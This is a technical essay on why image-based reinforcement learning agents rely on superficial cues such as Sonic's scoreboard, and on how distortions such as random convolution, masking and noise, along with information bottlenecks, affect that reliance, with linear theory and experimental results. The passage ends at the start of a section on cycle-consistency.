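# Distorting what reinforcement learning agents see, to stop them relying on superficial features

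## Why agents learn superficial features and how distorting the image could stop it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Many agents see their environment only as images. Those images contain details that matter for the task and accidental ones that merely coincide with success during training. An agent can learn to act on the accidental details, which works until someone changes the game or moves a robot to another room. Researchers have tried to prevent this by distorting the training images (recolouring them, covering parts of them or shuffling their pieces) so that the accidental details no longer help the agent earn reward.

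In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game in which a character runs sideways through each level. They rewarded horizontal progress, trained the agents until they reached a reward of 5,000, and then tested them on 11 unseen levels. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top-left corner, along with clouds and background textures. All of these track progress, because the clock advances as the character does and the scenery scrolls backward as the character moves forward.

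A highlighted scoreboard could still be harmless, so Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It also reached 5,000. The agent couldn't see the character, enemies or ground, so it had presumably learned which button to press at each reading of the clock, which is enough when a level unfolds the same way every time.

They also tried the reverse, covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on the unseen levels rose from 1052 to 1141 for NatureCNN, a small image-processing network, and from 1130 to 1250 for IMPALA, a more elaborate network of similar size. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains were about two and three standard deviations. The effect is believable but modest. Test reward stayed far below the training figure of 5,000 (a rough comparison, since the test runs began from various starting positions), and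 the agents could still learn from the clouds and textures.

### States, observations and policies

The *state* of an environment is everything that determines what happens next, including where the character and the enemies are. The *observation* is what the agent receives at each step, here an image that the game renders from the state. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid o)$, is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ for an observation $o$. Training searches for a policy with a high *return*, which is the sum of all later rewards, usually with distant rewards counting for less.

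The agent's network turns each image it observes into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and bases its actions on it. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) uses a self-driving car to illustrate what a good representation contains. It should include the positions and speeds of other vehicles and the status of the traffic lights, but not the colour of the buildings. An agent can't learn the best policy if its representation contains too little information, and it learns more slowly if there is too much.

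Whether a policy has learned the task or a cue shows only when it runs somewhere new. *Zero-shot transfer* means performance in a changed environment without any further training there. In Procgen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels, the usual protocol trains an agent on 200 fixed levels of a game and tests it on the full range. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the two average returns:

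$$\text{gap}(\pi) = R_{\text{train}}(\pi) - R_{\text{test}}(\pi).$$

A small gap between training and test performance can be misleading. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a policy playing at chance level in both has a gap of zero, and that test levels may be easier or harder than training levels. The survey recommends reporting the gap in addition to test performance. The Sonic figures above are test rewards, so a blackout that only made the agents worse in training could not have produced them.

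### Why reward does not rule out the cue

Reward measures what an agent achieved and carries no information about which pixels it used. Suppose the right action depends on a quantity $u$, say the distance to the next obstacle, and that a clock reading $v$ happens to equal $u$ throughout training. Let the agent act on the mixture

$$\alpha u + (1-\alpha)v.$$

Every value of $\alpha$ then produces the same actions and the same reward. The learning algorithm compares returns, so it does not favour the obstacle ($\alpha = 1$) over the clock ($\alpha = 0$). On a new level, $u$ and $v$ differ, so the agent's actions and reward depend on $\alpha$. More practice on the old levels would not help. Song and colleagues make the same point with ordinary least-squares regression, where a model with more inputs than data points has many perfect fits, some of them useless on other data. They call the resulting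 failure in agents observational overfitting and model it formally.

When reward doesn't determine which features an agent relies on, ease of learning often does. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes a shortcut as a feature that is easier to learn than the relevant one, and that an agent can rely on even when the relevant feature predicts the correct action better. A scoreboard fits this description well because it stays in the same corner of every frame, whereas obstacles move and change shape.

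So the cue need not be perfectly reliable, though it probably has to be fairly reliable. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) examined language-model agents that learn by reinforcement when to call a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. Some of the agents chose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt. They did this more when the cue and the task were more strongly correlated, and the effect largely disappeared when the correlation was below about 80%. The study used text prompts in deliberately constructed datasets, so I would not assume the 80% figure applies to images, and the paper does not suggest that it does.

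The same experiments show an exception to the claim that reward cannot penalise a shortcut. Adding a reward for using a tool only when the task needed it, as judged by a second language model, eliminated the shortcuts without hurting task performance. This approach can work if a judge can tell at each step whether the agent had a good reason for its action. That is much harder to judge for a single press of the jump button than for a tool call, whereas covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle takes almost no effort.

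### Shortcuts in Atari agents

The Sonic result is from 2019 and covers one game. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for the same weakness across the Atari games, long the field's standard test. They tested DQN, C51 and i-DQN, which learn to estimate how much each action is worth, and PPO and IMPALA, which adjust the policy directly. They also tested agents built around objects instead of raw pixels, including SCoBots, which applies symbolic rules to objects, and OCCAM, which masks out the background. Most of the agents came already trained from their developers' repositories, and all had trained on 200 million frames.

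The source code of the games is proprietary, so the team changed them by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game ran. Some changes affect only the picture, such as the colour of an object. Others affect how the game plays, such as stopping the cars in *Freeway* or shifting the shields in *Space Invaders* by one to three pixels. The team aimed to make the games no harder, and often easier, so that added difficulty could not explain a fall in score.

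Across 17 games and about 30 variations, every type of agent lost performance overall. SCoBots lost the least, about 20%. IMPALA still played better than expert humans on average in the altered games, so a large drop did not always mean poor play. People adapted far better than the agents did. In that test, 128 people practised one game each for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes apiece. These results come from a preprint that was also presented at workshops (Delfosse and Blüml, 2025).

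*Pong* is the most convincing case because the researchers knew which cue to suspect. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height. In the altered game, the opponent freezes whenever the ball travels toward the agent. This makes returning the ball no harder, but agents that relied on the opponent's paddle fail. Saliency maps had not exposed this reliance, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly. Such maps show which parts of the image a network is sensitive to but not how it uses them, which is also why the scoreboard-only training run is better evidence than the highlighted scoreboard.

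I think falling scores alone are weaker evidence for the wider conclusion that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. A change that seems to a person to simplify the game may still produce images unlike any the agent saw in training. An agent that has never seen a stationary car might fail at *Freeway* because its network handles unfamiliar input badly, even if it never relied on any particular cue.

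A sharper test swaps the cue and leaves everything else the same. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this with robot models that act on camera images and a spoken or written instruction. In training, task A always comes with visual cue A and task B with visual cue B. The test switches the cues and counts how often the robot attempts the task paired with the cue in training instead of the task in the instruction. If the robot fails without attempting the other task, that does not count as taking the shortcut. An equivalent test in Sonic would paste the clock from one moment of a level onto the picture from another and check whether the agent's actions follow the clock or the picture.

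### Three kinds of distortion

*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) groups the available distortions by technique. For the problem of superficial features, grouping them by what they do to the image is more useful, because each kind relies on a different assumption about the task.

**Changing the appearance.** The simplest method is to convert the image to greyscale. Colour jitter randomly varies its brightness, contrast and saturation. *Random convolution* passes the image through a single layer of small filters with new random weights each time, which changes the scene's colours and textures but mostly keeps its shapes. These methods are suitable only when the agent doesn't need the colour or texture they change. The self-driving car can ignore the colour and texture of buildings, but it needs to see the colour of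 traffic lights.

Some distortions hide part of the image. Cutout covers a randomly placed rectangle, and a variant fills the rectangle with a random colour. Random cropping removes strips at the edges, which is safe when the robot stands in the middle of the frame. Song and colleagues instead aimed their black rectangle at a cue they already knew they wanted to remove. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) also hides selectively, masking the regions of a robot's view that are not salient. Selective hiding requires a person or another model to decide correctly what is irrelevant. Random hiding avoids that decision but sometimes covers what the agent needs to see.

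Scrambling an image keeps its contents but changes where they appear. CLOP, a method in Ma and colleagues' survey, does this inside the network. The last image-processing layer produces a grid of cells, each summarising one region of the picture, and CLOP swaps the cells' positions while keeping each cell's contents together. This assumes that exact position matters less than what is present, which is a bold assumption in control tasks. Even flipping an image, a milder change, can teach the agent the wrong response if the recorded action is still "left" after the picture has been mirrored.

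Some techniques straddle these groups. Blending a training image with an unrelated photograph, for instance, changes its appearance and partly hides it.

Any of the three can act as a *regulariser*, something added to training that steers the learner away from solutions that fit only the training data. Echchahed and Castro distinguish two ways of using them. The agent can train on distorted images along with the originals, or the training objective can penalise differences between the network's outputs for an image and its distorted copy.

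Choosing how strongly to distort the image involves a trade-off. Ma and colleagues note that gentle changes, which leave the correct action and its value untouched, help an agent learn from less experience but add too little variety to prepare it for new surroundings. Stronger changes can supply that variety if the designer knows roughly what will differ later, but they also make the agent's estimates of future reward noisier and can destabilise training. *DeGuV* (2025), a paper on robot manipulation, says that distortion widens the range of inputs the agent has to master, so it learns less from each interaction.

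### Ignoring and reconstructing

Distortion can serve two quite different aims, and descriptions of these methods often run them together. One is to make the agent ignore something. The technical name is *invariance*, and *DeGuV* defines it for representations: if $s$ is the original input and $\bar{s}$ its visually altered version, an encoder $f$ should give

$$f(s) = f(\bar{s}).$$

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition* requires only that the action be invariant to the shortcut, $P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$, where $u$ is the relevant feature and $v$ the shortcut. This is weaker than requiring an invariant representation. An invariant representation guarantees invariant actions, but a network can also represent the scoreboard without letting it affect the actions. Better scores after training with distortion therefore don't show that the network has stopped representing the shortcut. Invariance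 is also not enough by itself, since a network that outputs the same numbers for every image is perfectly invariant, but its output contains no information about the image. The agent still needs the reward to learn what information to keep.

The other aim is *reconstruction*, in which the network has to recover the missing or altered parts of the image from the rest. Usually a second network, the decoder, redraws the original image from the representation, and training penalises the errors. The representation therefore has to hold information about the whole image, whether or not the task needs it. Echchahed and Castro describe the typical failure, in which the relevant features fill only a small part of the image and the network may preserve irrelevant detail at their expense. The ball in *Pong*, for example, matters to the task but covers very few pixels.

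Covering Sonic's scoreboard with a black rectangle can therefore have opposite effects, depending on the training objective. If training continues on reward alone, the agent must act without the clock. But if a decoder must also redraw the covered digits, training encourages the network to infer the time from the rest of the scene and store it, which is the information the rectangle was meant to remove.

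Even without a decoder, an agent can learn to reconstruct a hidden part of the image if that part affects the reward. When the ball in *Pong* is hidden for a few frames, the agent still has to put its paddle in the right place. It might remember the ball's path and continue it, which would improve what the network encodes. Or it might look at the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball, and then hiding part of the image would have strengthened the shortcut.

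## What theory says about training on distorted observations

The Sonic scoreboard is one case of a general pattern, and Song and colleagues built a model of it. In their model the underlying game never changes. It keeps the same states, actions, rewards and rules for what happens next, and only the picture differs between levels. In level $\theta$, the agent observes

$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big),$$

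where $s$ is the state. The function $f$ produces features that look the same in every level, such as the character and the enemies. The function $g_\theta$ produces features that look different in each level, such as background textures, and $h$ combines the two into one image.

Both kinds of feature depend on the state, which is why $g_\theta$ can mislead an agent so badly. Ma and colleagues compare this model with several related models, including the Block MDP, in which the irrelevant part of the image comes from a separate noise variable. This noise might distract an agent, but it carries no information about where the next obstacle is. In the model of Song and colleagues, $g_\theta(s)$ can contain everything the agent needs to know, encoded differently in each level. An agent that has learned the encodings for its training levels can play those levels without using $f$.

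Song and colleagues tested how far this can go by training networks on the $g_\theta$ part alone, in a synthetic control task. NatureCNN memorised 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA memorised 2 but not 5, and an enlarged IMPALA could not memorise even 2. The shortcut therefore becomes harder to learn as the number of levels grows, although the limit depends heavily on the network. This is a first reason to expect distortion to work, because recolouring the background of a training image is much like drawing a new $\theta$. It adds levels with almost no extra effort, provided that it leaves $f(s)$ alone.

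### Why training keeps the spurious part

Song and colleagues used the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, to get exact results. The state is a list of numbers, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the agent's penalty grows with the squares of both. The features $f(s) = W_c s$ and $g_\theta(s) = W_\theta s$ are also linear, and each matrix re-encodes the state without losing information. The policy multiplies the observation by a matrix $K$. By default, $f$ outputs 100 numbers and $g_\theta$ outputs 1,000.

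Suppose the best action is $Ps$. One policy is best across all levels, and it puts zero weight on $g_\theta$. With a single training level, however, every policy of the form

$$K = \big[\,\alpha P W_c^{\top},\;\; (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^{\top}\,\big]$$

produces exactly the same actions, whatever the value of $\alpha$. This is the mixture of obstacle and clock from the previous section, written with matrices.

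The starting weights can determine which of these policies training finds. Suppose the agent sees a number $x$ and a copy $z = x$, and outputs $w_x x + w_z z$, which should equal $x$. The error depends only on the sum $w_x + w_z$, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. If both weights start at 0, they end at 0.5 each. If they start at 0.2 and 0.6, they end at 0.3 and 0.7. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent doesn't move weight from the copy to the original because that wouldn't reduce the error.

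Song and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a one-step version of the control problem, in which the agent acts once and then pays the cost. If $K$ starts at zero, training on $m$ levels leaves a share $m/(m+1)$ of the correct weight on the invariant features and $1/(m+1)$ on the spurious features of each training level. With one level, that is half and half. The expected cost on a new level simplifies to

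$$\frac{n}{2(m+1)^2}\left(1 + \frac{mn}{p}\right),$$

where $n$ is the size of the state and $p$ the number of spurious dimensions. (The proof assumes that the spurious features of different levels do not overlap.) More levels reduce this cost quickly.

Random starting weights add a second cost, which can be far larger. Any part of the initial $K$ that makes no difference on the training levels gets no gradient, so training leaves it unchanged. For $n = 10$, $p = 1{,}000$, ten levels and starting weights with variance 1, this second cost is 50 by the theorem, while the formula above gives about 0.05.

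In the full many-step problem, Song and colleagues measured a generalisation gap that grew roughly with the square root of the number of spurious dimensions, so four times as many would double the gap. They did not prove this, and the one-step theorem contains no such growth. They suspect that gradient descent finds worse solutions in the many-step problem because its loss surface is more complicated.

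### Noise as a penalty on weights

Minimizing the training error alone does not shrink the unwanted weights, but adding random noise to the inputs can. Bishop (1995) explained why in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* for ordinary supervised learning, where a network learns from fixed examples with known answers.

Let $y(x)$ be the network's output and $t$ the target. Add to each input $x_i$ a small random number $\xi_i$ with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$, independent of the others. The output then becomes approximately

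$$y(x+\xi) \approx y(x) + \sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}.$$

Now square the error and average over the noise. Terms with a single $\xi_i$ vanish because the noise has mean zero. The squared first-order terms remain and contribute $\eta^2(\partial y/\partial x_i)^2$ for each input. The second derivatives also leave a term, multiplied by the prediction error $y - t$. Bishop showed that this term drops out, to the same order of approximation, at the solution that training aims for, where the output equals the average target for each input. Training with noise therefore amounts to minimising

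$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-t)^2\big] + \eta^2\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The added term penalises steep responses, since a network that reacts strongly to an input also reacts strongly to noise in that input.

For a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is simply the weight $w_i$. There are no higher-order terms to neglect, so the result holds for noise of any size, and the noise can differ between inputs:

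$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i w_i(x_i+\xi_i) - t\Big)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i - t\Big)^2\Big] + \sum_i \sigma_i^2 w_i^2.$$

Each input's noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ sets the price of its weight.

The argument also applies to distortions other than additive noise. In *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022) derived the penalty for any random distortion that leaves the inputs of a linear model unchanged on average. Random masking, for example, sets each input to zero with probability $\beta$ and scales up the rest to preserve the average. The penalty on $w_i^2$ is then $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times the mean square of input $i$. If an input's mean square is 1, masking it half the time has the same effect as adding noise of variance 1 to it.

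### A feature and its copy

These penalties determine what happens in the two-number example. The target is $x$, and the model sees $x$ and $z$, both with mean zero and variance 1. During training $z = x$. At test $z$ is independent of $x$, as when a new level breaks the link between the clock and the obstacles. With noise variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$, training minimises

$$(1 - w_x - w_z)^2 + \sigma_x^2 w_x^2 + \sigma_z^2 w_z^2,$$

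and setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$w_x = \frac{\sigma_z^2}{\sigma_x^2\sigma_z^2 + \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_z^2}, \qquad w_z = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2\sigma_z^2 + \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_z^2}.$$

The test error, measured without noise, is $(1-w_x)^2 + w_z^2$. Without any noise, the formulas have no single solution, so the first row below uses the equal weights that gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

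| Noise variance on $x$ | Noise variance on $z$ | $w_x$ | $w_z$ | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 (0.56) |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 1.53 |

Adding noise only to the copy removes the shortcut completely. Equal noise on both inputs gives a higher test error than no noise, because it shrinks both weights and leaves the model as dependent on $z$ as on $x$. Distortion helps here only when it degrades the shortcut more than the true feature. The reverse case, shown in the last row, seriously harms test performance.

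The ratio of the weights is $w_x/w_z = \sigma_z^2/\sigma_x^2$, so only the relative noise determines which input the model relies on more. The absolute noise level still affects the test error. The row with variances 1 and 10 has the same ratio as the row with 0.1 and 1, but about eight times the error, because the stronger noise on $x$ makes the model respond too weakly to both inputs.

This limits when the distortions described earlier should help. Heavy colour changes should help when colour is the shortcut and the task depends on shape, because they add much more noise to colour than to shape. Adding equal random noise to every pixel does not guarantee such a difference.

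An exact copy is an extreme case, because the training data then contain no information about which input is the real one. If the copy is imperfect, a linear model with enough data can learn to rely on the real input alone, but adding equal noise to both inputs interferes with this. Suppose $x$ and $z$ have a correlation of 0.9 in training. Without noise, the best weights are 1 on $x$ and 0 on $z$. Noise of variance 0.1 on both inputs raises the weight on $z$ to about 0.23, and noise of variance 1 raises it to 0.28, because both inputs are now unreliable readings of the same quantity and combining them reduces the model's errors. Only very strong noise lowers the weight on $z$ again (to 0.07 at variance 10), and by then the model responds weakly to $x$ as well.

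In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved a general form of this. To measure reliance on a spurious feature, they used a method similar to a cue swap, replacing the true feature with an unrelated one, keeping the spurious feature, and computing how strongly the model's output still varied with the original label. For linear regression with ample data, this reliance is close to zero without a weight penalty. As an equal penalty on all weights grows, the reliance rises, then eventually falls as the outputs shrink towards zero.

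They also proved that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where a stronger penalty still increases reliance on the spurious feature. This happens because the spurious feature helps prediction as long as the link between the features holds. Someone who tunes the strength of uniform noise by testing on levels like the training levels may therefore choose a setting that makes the agent rely more on the spurious feature.

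### Hiding an input

Masking can be worse still if it falls on the wrong input. Return to the exact copy and suppose that training hides $x$ (sets it to zero) with probability $q$ and never hides $z$. The average error is

$$(1-q)(1-w_x-w_z)^2 + q(1-w_z)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the weights add up to 1, and the second is zero only when $w_z = 1$. So for any $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, the only best solution is $w_z = 1$ and $w_x = 0$. Hiding $x$ in one example out of ten is enough to make the model rely wholly on the copy. Its test error is then 2, twice that of a model that always outputs zero.

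If training hides $z$ instead, the model relies on $x$, which is the argument for covering Sonic's scoreboard. A mask that always covers both inputs doesn't favor either one. Hiding each input independently half the time gives a test error of 5/9, the same as equal noise of variance 1. So random masking, like random noise, depends on affecting one input more than the other. A difference in size can cause this imbalance, because a random rectangle is more likely to completely cover a small ball than a background that fills the screen.

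The damage occurs because the model has to estimate $x$ from the remaining inputs when $x$ is missing. Under squared error, the best estimate is $\mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{rest}]$. Any input that predicts $x$ in the training data improves this estimate, and the error is the same whether the input predicts $x$ because of how the game works or by coincidence in the training levels.

In the *Pong* example with the hidden ball, suppose the ball's height has variance 1 and can be estimated from two cues with independent errors. The ball's earlier path gives the height with an error variance of 0.2, and the opponent's paddle gives it with an error variance of 0.05. (These numbers are invented.) The best linear estimate puts a weight of about 0.19 on the path and 0.77 on the paddle. The paddle gets four times the weight only because it happened to be more accurate in training.

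Observational dropout, a training method that withholds whole observations at some time steps, also relies on the pressure to predict what is missing. This pressure helps when the best available predictor also works in new environments. The designer has to hide or disrupt predictors that work only by accident in training too, so that the agent can't rely on them.

### Compressing the representation

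Another line of theory concerns noise added inside the network. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, observed that an agent sees little variety early in training because it keeps meeting states close to its starting point. Accidental correlations are common in such a small sample. They argued that the agent should therefore base its actions on as little information about the state as possible, since compressed features have a better worst-case guarantee of generalisation.

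Their method, an *information bottleneck*, turns the representation $z$ into a random draw that depends on the state, and trains the agent to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(a \mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first term makes $z$ useful for choosing actions, and training weights each action by how much better it turned out than expected. The second term measures how far the distribution of $z$ in a given state departs from a fixed normal distribution. If the two distributions were identical in every state, $z$ would contain no information about the state. The second term therefore penalizes the agent for each detail it encodes, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

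Igl and colleagues acknowledge that compression does not guarantee robustness when the data change. They still consider it reasonable to assume that compression leads to robustness in most environments, because many rely on something consistent, such as the laws of physics.

That assumption is plausible in the model of Song and colleagues. Each training level has its own code $g_\theta$, so an agent that relies on the codes has to store many of them, while one set of invariant features works for every level. Compression should therefore favour the invariant features. But if the clock and the obstacles indicate the same action throughout training, the most compressed representation records little more than that action. The network can compute the action from either the clock or the obstacles, so compression does not favour the obstacles.

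An experiment by Igl and colleagues fits the favourable case. They built a classification dataset in which each input contained the class label twice, once as a pattern that also appeared in the test data and once as a pattern that did not. They varied how many different forms the second pattern took. All the methods fitted the training data perfectly, so the test error showed which pattern each had learned. The bottleneck learned the first pattern from fewer examples than weight decay or dropout (which randomly switches off units inside the network), and also learned it when the two patterns differed only slightly in how widely they applied.

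In reinforcement learning the results were more mixed. On *CoinRun*, a platform game with 500 training levels, the bottleneck improved test scores when Igl and colleagues combined it with weight decay, image distortion and the noise control described below. Without weight decay and image distortion, it sped up learning but did not prevent overfitting, and test scores fell as training went on. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports gains in mazes and simulated control tasks, including a pole-balancing policy that worked with physical parameters more than ten times larger than those in training. However, these parameters affect how the environment behaves rather than how it looks.

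### Noise when the policy collects its own data

Igl and colleagues explain that noise can spoil a reinforcement learning agent's training data because the agent gathers the data itself, whereas a supervised learning dataset is fixed. A noisy policy may take a bad action that ends the episode early, so the agent never sees the rewards that would have followed. Noise also disturbs the agent's estimates of future reward, which every update relies on. Methods such as PPO reuse data that a slightly older version of the policy collected. They correct for this with the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's, which becomes erratic if the two probabilities contain different noise.

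Their remedy, *selective noise injection*, switches the noise off while the agent plays and while it estimates future reward. The policy update then mixes two gradients computed from the same clean data:

$$\lambda\, G_{\text{clean}} + (1-\lambda)\, G_{\text{noisy}}.$$

The clean gradient keeps learning stable, and the noisy one regularises. On *CoinRun*, an equal mixture of the two worked better for the bottleneck than the clean gradient alone.

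The difference was largest in a grid world where the agent crosses one, two or three rooms in a new layout each episode. Agents with the bottleneck and selective noise solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room layouts. The other fully trained agents solved fewer than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts. These results support the combination, but because both parts contribute, they do not isolate the benefit of compression.

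The same reasoning applies to distorted images. An agent could choose its actions from clean images and see distorted copies only during updates. The distortion would still regularise the policy, but the agent would no longer run into an enemy because a rectangle covered it.

### Where the linear results stop

The two-input example treats the true feature and the shortcut as separate numbers, each with a known amount of noise, but a deep network receives pixels and has to construct both features. The same distortion might affect an edge, a colour and a printed digit very differently, and nobody can know $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$ in advance. Bishop's result covers nonlinear networks, but only for small noise, and a black rectangle or a random recolouring is a large change.

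The linear model must use the same weights whether or not $x$ is visible, which is why occasional masking makes it rely entirely on $z$. A deep nonlinear network can detect the black rectangle and use $z$ only when the rectangle is there. The masking result is therefore a reason to expect such a network to *encode* the shortcut, but it does not establish that the network will act on the shortcut when the true feature is visible.

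Even small networks depart from the linear theory. Bombari and Mondelli's theorem for linear models predicts almost no reliance on spurious features when the weight penalty is close to zero, but the two-layer networks they trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks relied on such features substantially. They found a similar effect in a simpler nonlinear model with many parameters, which behaves like linear regression with a built-in penalty. Song and colleagues found that adding layers to a linear policy narrowed the generalisation gap, although the extra layers do not let the policy represent any new functions. Generalisation evidently depends on how training reaches a solution, as well as on which solutions are available. In Song and colleagues' experiments, formulas from supervised learning that use the size of the weights predicted the gap very poorly.

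When an agent acts, its behaviour also affects how strongly a cue correlates with the right action. Sonic's clock predicts the next obstacle only while the agent moves through the level at a consistent pace. An agent that starts to rely on the clock plays more consistently, which makes the clock a more reliable cue. Distortion that makes the agent stumble would weaken this link and might push it to watch the obstacles. But it might instead end episodes so early that the agent sees only the first few screens, where memorising is easiest. We cannot determine which would happen by analysing regression on a fixed dataset.

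## Experiments that change colours and textures

The direct way to learn how a distortion affects agents is to train some with it and others without it, then compare their scores in changed environments. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this with random convolution in *Network Randomization*.

### How network randomisation works

Lee and colleagues draw a new random filter at the start of each round of training. Each colour value in the filtered image is a weighted sum of 27 numbers, the three colour values of the same pixel and of each of its eight neighbours. The weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. Edges stay roughly where they were, because each new pixel depends only on its immediate surroundings. They apply the same filter to the whole image, so two objects of the same colour still match.

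Each round has a 0.1 probability of using clean images instead of filtered ones, because training on filtered images alone can make learning harder. Lee and colleagues tested different probabilities, and 0.1 gave the best results on unseen levels.

The agent plays on the filtered images, and the learning algorithm (PPO) updates the policy on the same images. Using one filter for both steps probably keeps PPO's ratio of new to old action probabilities from becoming erratic.

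A second loss, called *feature matching*, encourages the network to compute the same features with and without the filter. If $h$ is the output of the last layer before the action and $f(o;\phi)$ is the image after a filter with weights $\phi$, this loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert h(f(o;\phi)) - h(o)\rVert^2\,\big].$$

Lee and colleagues add this term to the ordinary policy loss with a weight of 0.002. At test time, the agent passes each image through ten fresh filters and averages the resulting action probabilities. Using more than ten filters brought little further improvement.

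### Bright dogs and dark cats

Before training any agents, Lee and colleagues tried the filters on an image classification task with a known shortcut. All the dogs in the training photographs were bright and all the cats were dark, while the test photographs showed dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary ResNet-18 image network scored 95.0% on the training set and 40.3% on the test set. If the test set holds similar numbers of dogs and cats, random guessing would score about 50%, so the lower score suggests that the network was classifying the animals by brightness or colour.

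Random convolution raised test accuracy to 84.4%. Converting the images to grey gave 70.9%. Accuracy was much lower with the other distortions, at 47.1% for inverting colours half the time, 43.5% for colour jitter and 41.2% for cutout. Each figure is an average of three runs. The team chose the learning rate and batch size on a validation set that also contained dark dogs and bright cats, so they tuned the methods with some knowledge of the shift. But this was true of every method, and there were only a few settings to choose from.

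The filter's weights help to explain the result. A set of weights and its exact negative are equally likely, and the negative turns a bright dog into a dark one, so over many rounds the brightness of a filtered image does not indicate which animal it shows. The colour jitter only multiplied brightness by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, which left most bright animals brighter than most dark ones.

Inversion swaps bright and dark, but it barely helped. The network may have learned one rule for normal photographs and another for negatives, much as an agent can memorise a separate code for each training level. Random filters produce far too many versions of a photograph for the network to learn a separate rule for each.

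### One level of CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, the agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, avoiding pits and moving obstacles. Lee and colleagues trained agents on a single level with a blue desert background for 100 million steps, then changed only the background. The 26 new backgrounds included a seabed and several views of space. The table gives the average of three runs for each method.

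| Training method | Success on the training background (%) | Success on unseen backgrounds (%) | Two-way cycle-consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 100 | 34.6 | 18.9 |
| Dropout | 100 | 25.3 | 13.3 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 98.3 | 34.1 | 24.4 |
| Cutout | 100 | 41.9 | 27.8 |
| Inversion | 95.0 | 37.5 | 17.8 |
| Greying | 100 | 26.9 | 17.7 |
| Colour jitter | 100 | 43.1 | 32.2 |
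| Random convolution | 95.0 | 76.7 | 64.7 |
| Random convolution with feature matching | 100 | 78.1 | 67.8 |

These agents had the same network, learning algorithm, level and amount of training, so the random filters caused the rise from 34.6% to 76.7%. That rise is many times larger than the spread between runs (4.5 points for plain PPO and 1.3 for random convolution). Feature matching added less than two points, which is too little to distinguish from chance with three runs. The penalty on squared weights made no difference, as expected, because it treats every input alike.

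The reason the filters helped is less certain. The plain agent may have relied on the desert background as a cue, or its network may have handled unfamiliar pictures badly. Replacing the background removes the cue and also makes the picture unfamiliar, so this test cannot separate the two explanations. In the photographs of dogs and cats, by contrast, the shortcut led to the wrong answer.

Greying gave 26.9% here, below plain training, but its results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 13.1 points) that it may have done no harm. Lee and colleagues do not explain why it helped with the photographs but not in the game. A likely reason is that greying removes only hue. If the dogs and cats differed partly in hue, removing it would weaken the shortcut. But a seabed or a galaxy also differs from a desert in shading and pattern, which remain in a grey picture. Greying also changes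 a given image the same way every time, so the agent still trains on a single background.

Another possible reason is that this version of *CoinRun* shows the character's speed as two coloured boxes in the corner of the screen, which greying could make harder to read. But the random filters also recolour the boxes, and agents trained with those filters did well.

### Cycle-consistency

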